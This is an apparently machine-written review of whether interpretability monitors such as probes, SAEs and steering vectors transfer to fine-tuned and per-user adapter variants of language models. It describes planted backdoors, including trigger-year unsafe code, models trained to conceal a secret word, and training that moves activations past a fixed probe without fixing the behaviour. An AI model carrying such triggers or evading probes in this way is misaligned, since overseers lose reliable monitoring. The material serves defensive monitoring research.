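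If fine-tuning has rotated the weekday circle by a seventh of a turn within its plane, the map reverses the rotation, and the old probe's predictions are correct again. The map can also undo a shift, a tilt or a flattening. It can't separate Saturday from Monday if the variant now gives them the same activation. It also discards whatever the variant has added, because it is fitted only to predict the base model's activations. A repaired tool can therefore measure the old concepts accurately but fail to detect new ones.

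Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, showed that such maps work between models of different sizes. In each of three model families, they fitted a map in each direction between two models, with a penalty for failing to invert each other. On average over eight classification datasets, a probe transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M did about as well as one trained on Pythia-160M. Vectors that change the language of the answer transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for some languages but barely at all for others.

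The SAEs that Chen and colleagues transferred were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the receiving model. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions, so its SAE can cover only part of the larger model's activation space. A variant has the same width as its base model, so it would not have this problem. But they fitted their maps only on general web text and did not test transfer between a base model and its variants, so the case for using the method there is an inference.

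### Continuing to train the SAE

A transferred SAE can also be trained further. In the Pythia models, SAEs trained this way explained about 90 per cent of the variance after 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch required, including the computation for the map.

The saving in training can be much larger between a base model and its variant. In the 2024 tests of SAEs on Mistral-7B and its chat model, the base model's SAE was also trained further on the chat model's activations. Training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million activations. After 5 million more, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the chat model's own SAE, with fewer active features. It also handled the unusually large activations that it had failed on before. This was a first attempt, with no tuning of the settings.

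For one layer of 1,000 variants, the same procedure would take 5 billion activations instead of 800 billion. That is still enough to train six SAEs from scratch. Storage also grows with the number of variants. A thousand SAEs the size of Gemma Scope's have about 117 billion weights, while a thousand rank-16 adapters for Gemma-2-9B have 18 billion.

The researchers behind the 2024 result measured reconstruction on general text but did not compare how interpretable the features were, so the features' labels also remain unchecked. If continued training changes what some features respond to, someone has to check up to 16,384 descriptions for each variant, or at least those that a monitor relies on. Five million tokens is also far more than most users write. A user who writes 1,000 tokens a day would need almost 14 years to produce that many. Training would have to rely mostly on other text, where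 what the adapter learned from that user might rarely appear.

### Searching for what a variant has added

Two kinds of dictionary compare the models directly to look for new structure, which none of these repairs is designed to find. A crosscoder computes one sparse code from both models' activations and has a separate decoder for each model. If a feature's decoder vector is long for the variant and close to zero for the base model, the feature is specific to the variant. A difference SAE, the kind that Prasanth K trained on LoRA adapters, learns only from the difference between the two models' activations.

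A standard crosscoder tends to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, *Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026). If an adapter affects one token in a hundred and contributes 3 per cent of the variance there, ignoring it adds only 0.03 per cent to the total error. The crosscoder can use only a few features at a time, and training assigns them to the much larger structure that the models share.

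Their modified version adds a penalty for mispredicting the difference between the models, and it reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may contribute to that prediction. It also trains on answers written by each model, because the effects of fine-tuning appear in those texts. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models that other researchers had trained, for instance, to believe false facts or conceal a secret word. Steering with the three features that belonged most clearly to each variant induced or suppressed the trained behaviour. The method did about as well as simpler ones that examine activation differences without a dictionary, so training one is worthwhile mainly if one wants features to monitor afterwards.

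Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a standard crosscoder with a difference SAE on a variant of SmolLM2-360M, a small model, with a planted fault. The variant writes database code that attackers can exploit when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but usually writes safe code when the year is 2023. Each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how cleanly one of its features picks out the 2024 prompts. The difference SAE scored 0.40 at the main layer, and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

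The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it fired most strongly, or 125 out of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them, which gives a score of 0.40. The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low, because a feature that fired on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08. Both dictionaries had only 250,000 training tokens, so the crosscoder may not have had enough training. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who didn't know about the fault would have found it.

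*SAE on activation differences*, a preliminary study by Jacob and Santiago, did find features in an ordinary chat model without a planted target. They trained a difference SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, then looked for the tokens where the two models' predictions differed most and the features that contributed most to the difference. One feature seemed to discourage the phrase "or concerns". They tested it in a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. The hybrid ended a greeting with "or concerns" in 42 per cent of 1,000 answers. Adding the feature reduced this to 2 per cent. Another feature made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

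For LoRA variants, one can also inspect the adapter itself. In a rank-1 adapter, each adapted matrix has a single input direction, and the dot product with that direction gives one number per token for how strongly the adapter acts. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning examples. It achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning and produced 448 numbers per token. A language model judged 22 per cent of these to have one clear meaning, and an SAE trained on all 448 raised the share to 62 per cent. But steering with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results, so it remains uncertain how each one affects the answer.

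The studies used very different amounts of text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared separately trained models, so its figure in the table may be higher than a base model and its variant require:

| Method | Tokens per comparison or variant | Tokens for 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE on SmolLM2-360M | 250,000 | 250 million |
| Continued SAE training on Mistral-7B | 5 million | 5 billion |
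| Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Delta-Crosscoder | about 200 million | about 200 billion |
| New SAE for Mistral-7B | 800 million | 800 billion |

Crosscoders and difference SAEs also require running every token through two models. That much computation makes a crosscoder practical for investigating a few suspicious variants, but not for routine use on all of them.

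### Limiting drift during fine-tuning

A developer who controls the training can try to prevent the problem instead. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model and use a fixed SAE to measure the absolute change in each feature's value from the starting model, averaged over tokens. They add two terms to the training loss. The first penalises drift beyond a set limit in features that the new task doesn't use. The second penalises too little drift in features that the task does use, because the model could otherwise satisfy the first term by learning nothing.

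Their aim is to stop a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the version of the method that keeps no data from earlier tasks:

| Model and tasks | Score just after learning each task, ordinary → limited drift | Score after the whole sequence, ordinary → limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, eight varied tasks | 0.564 → 0.580 | 0.379 → 0.539 |
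| Llama-3.1-8B, eight varied tasks | 0.607 → 0.620 | 0.556 → 0.575 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ten biomedical tasks | 0.667 → 0.635 | 0.482 → 0.501 |

Learning suffered only on the biomedical tasks, by about 5 per cent, and each training step took 11 per cent longer. But the budget is loose. Ning and colleagues set it so that nine tenths of the features it covers would have stayed within it during ordinary fine-tuning on the first task. When they tightened it so that only eight tenths would have done so, training became unstable and the final score on Gemma's varied tasks fell from 0.538 to 0.420, although the neighbouring settings were stable. Strict protection can also limit how much a model learns. With an older method that protects individual weights, used at its strongest setting, Gemma kept 99 per cent of what it had learned, but its score just after learning each task was only 0.412.

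Ning and colleagues did not test whether probes, feature labels or steering vectors stayed valid, and there are reasons to doubt that all of them would. By design, the method changes the features that the task uses. For other features, it limits only the average drift on the task's own text, so a feature could still change a great deal on rare inputs. It also can't control directions that the SAE misses. The public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57 per cent of the variance on the researchers' data, so they had to train their own first.

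### Probes that take part in training

Training every variant until the base model's probe detects no harmful activations fails if the probe stays fixed, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* shows why. The experiments started from two chat models that comply with harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B model without its refusal direction and an early Mistral 7B model. At each step, the model wrote answers, and training pushed their activations towards the probe's harmless side. A penalty also kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones.

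With fixed probes, the probe's part of the training loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour enough. Updating the probes on labelled examples after every training step instead reduced harmfulness substantially. The same approach raised the honesty of Qwen3-14B under pressure to lie from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

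In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), linear probes fitted from scratch to the trained models still detected harmfulness and dishonesty. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The probes were tested on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, which is an easier test than a variant's own traffic.

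The retrained models became less harmful, but each openly refused in no more than 1 per cent of cases. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Much of the Mistral model's output on harmful prompts was garbled. After the honesty training, by contrast, answers remained coherent.

A probe used as a training signal for a variant therefore no longer provides independent evidence about that variant, however good its score. Checking the variant requires a newly fitted probe and labelled examples that were not used in training. Using one fixed probe to train a thousand variants would take the least work, but training against a fixed probe failed.

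### How many variants the evidence covers

All this matters most for a company with an adapter for every user, yet the tests of transfer cover few variants of any one model. The largest collection is in Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but that study examines weights and does not transfer a tool:

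| Study | Tool moved to the variants | Variants | Most from one starting model | Kind of variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutsyk and colleagues | SAE | 2 | 1 | Mathematics, Python |
| Galichin and colleagues | SAE | 6 | 1 | Chat |
| Chopra | SAE | 4 | 4 | Four separate tasks |
| Tsatsos | Probe | 8 | 2 | Distilled reasoning, chat |
| Sinii and colleagues | Steering vectors | 5 | 2 | Chat, mathematics |
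| Paul | None | 38 | 38 | Adapters with planted objectives |

None of these variants is an adapter trained on one person's conversations, so the evidence for per-user adapters comes from chat, task and deliberately altered models. A single user's data might change a model less than instruction tuning does, which would help a tool transfer. But repeated updates to the same adapter could accumulate intruder dimensions.

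Small samples also provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all eight of Tsatsos's variants count as successes and are a random sample of the variants one cares about, the true failure rate could be as high as 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level would take 299 variants without a failure. Checking only some of one's own variants has the same weakness. If a probe is broken on 10 out of 1,000 variants, a random check of 100 will miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

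### Choosing which variants to check from their weights

You can sometimes tell from an adapter's weights, without running the model, whether a variant needs a full check. If the adapter changes only layers after the one a probe reads, the probe needs at most a new threshold, but a steering vector at that layer still needs a test.

Paul's experiment is the most relevant one for other adapters. It includes 10 adapters trained on good example answers and 14 trained on reversed preference pairs, of which eight learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Another 10 were made by writing steering vectors directly into the adapter's matrices, and the last four were left over from an earlier experiment. Paul computed the singular value decomposition of each weight change and trained a simple classifier on the singular values and singular vectors.

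The classifier perfectly separated the healthy adapters from the altered ones, but the test set had only 11 adapters. All the healthy adapters and none of the altered ones came from supervised training, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the harm. The classifier also perfectly separated the two kinds of reversed preference, a comparison that avoids this problem, but that test set had only five adapters. Many of the adapters within each kind also differ mainly in the number of training steps, which makes them easier to group.

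Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score, based on the weights, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied 27 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for healthy adapters. Those trained to prefer unhelpful answers scored equally high but complied only 15 per cent of the time.

The classifier failed completely on adapters made from steering vectors, a method it had not been trained on. It rated all of them as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences (AUC 0.00). The steered adapters produced incoherent text, so this result may not generalize to other unfamiliar methods, but a monitor that rates a broken model as healthy can't be used to decide which variants to skip. Paul also found that the main directions of the weight changes were nearly orthogonal to the activation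 directions that separate the training objectives, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.098. An adapter's weights can therefore reveal what kind of training produced it without revealing whether a probe's direction still works.

Weights are more useful for deciding which variants to check first. An adapter should get priority if its weights look unlike those of the adapters already checked, or if it comes from a new training method. The others still need at least the labelled test, because none of these studies has shown that a base model's tools keep working when an adapter resembles those already checked.
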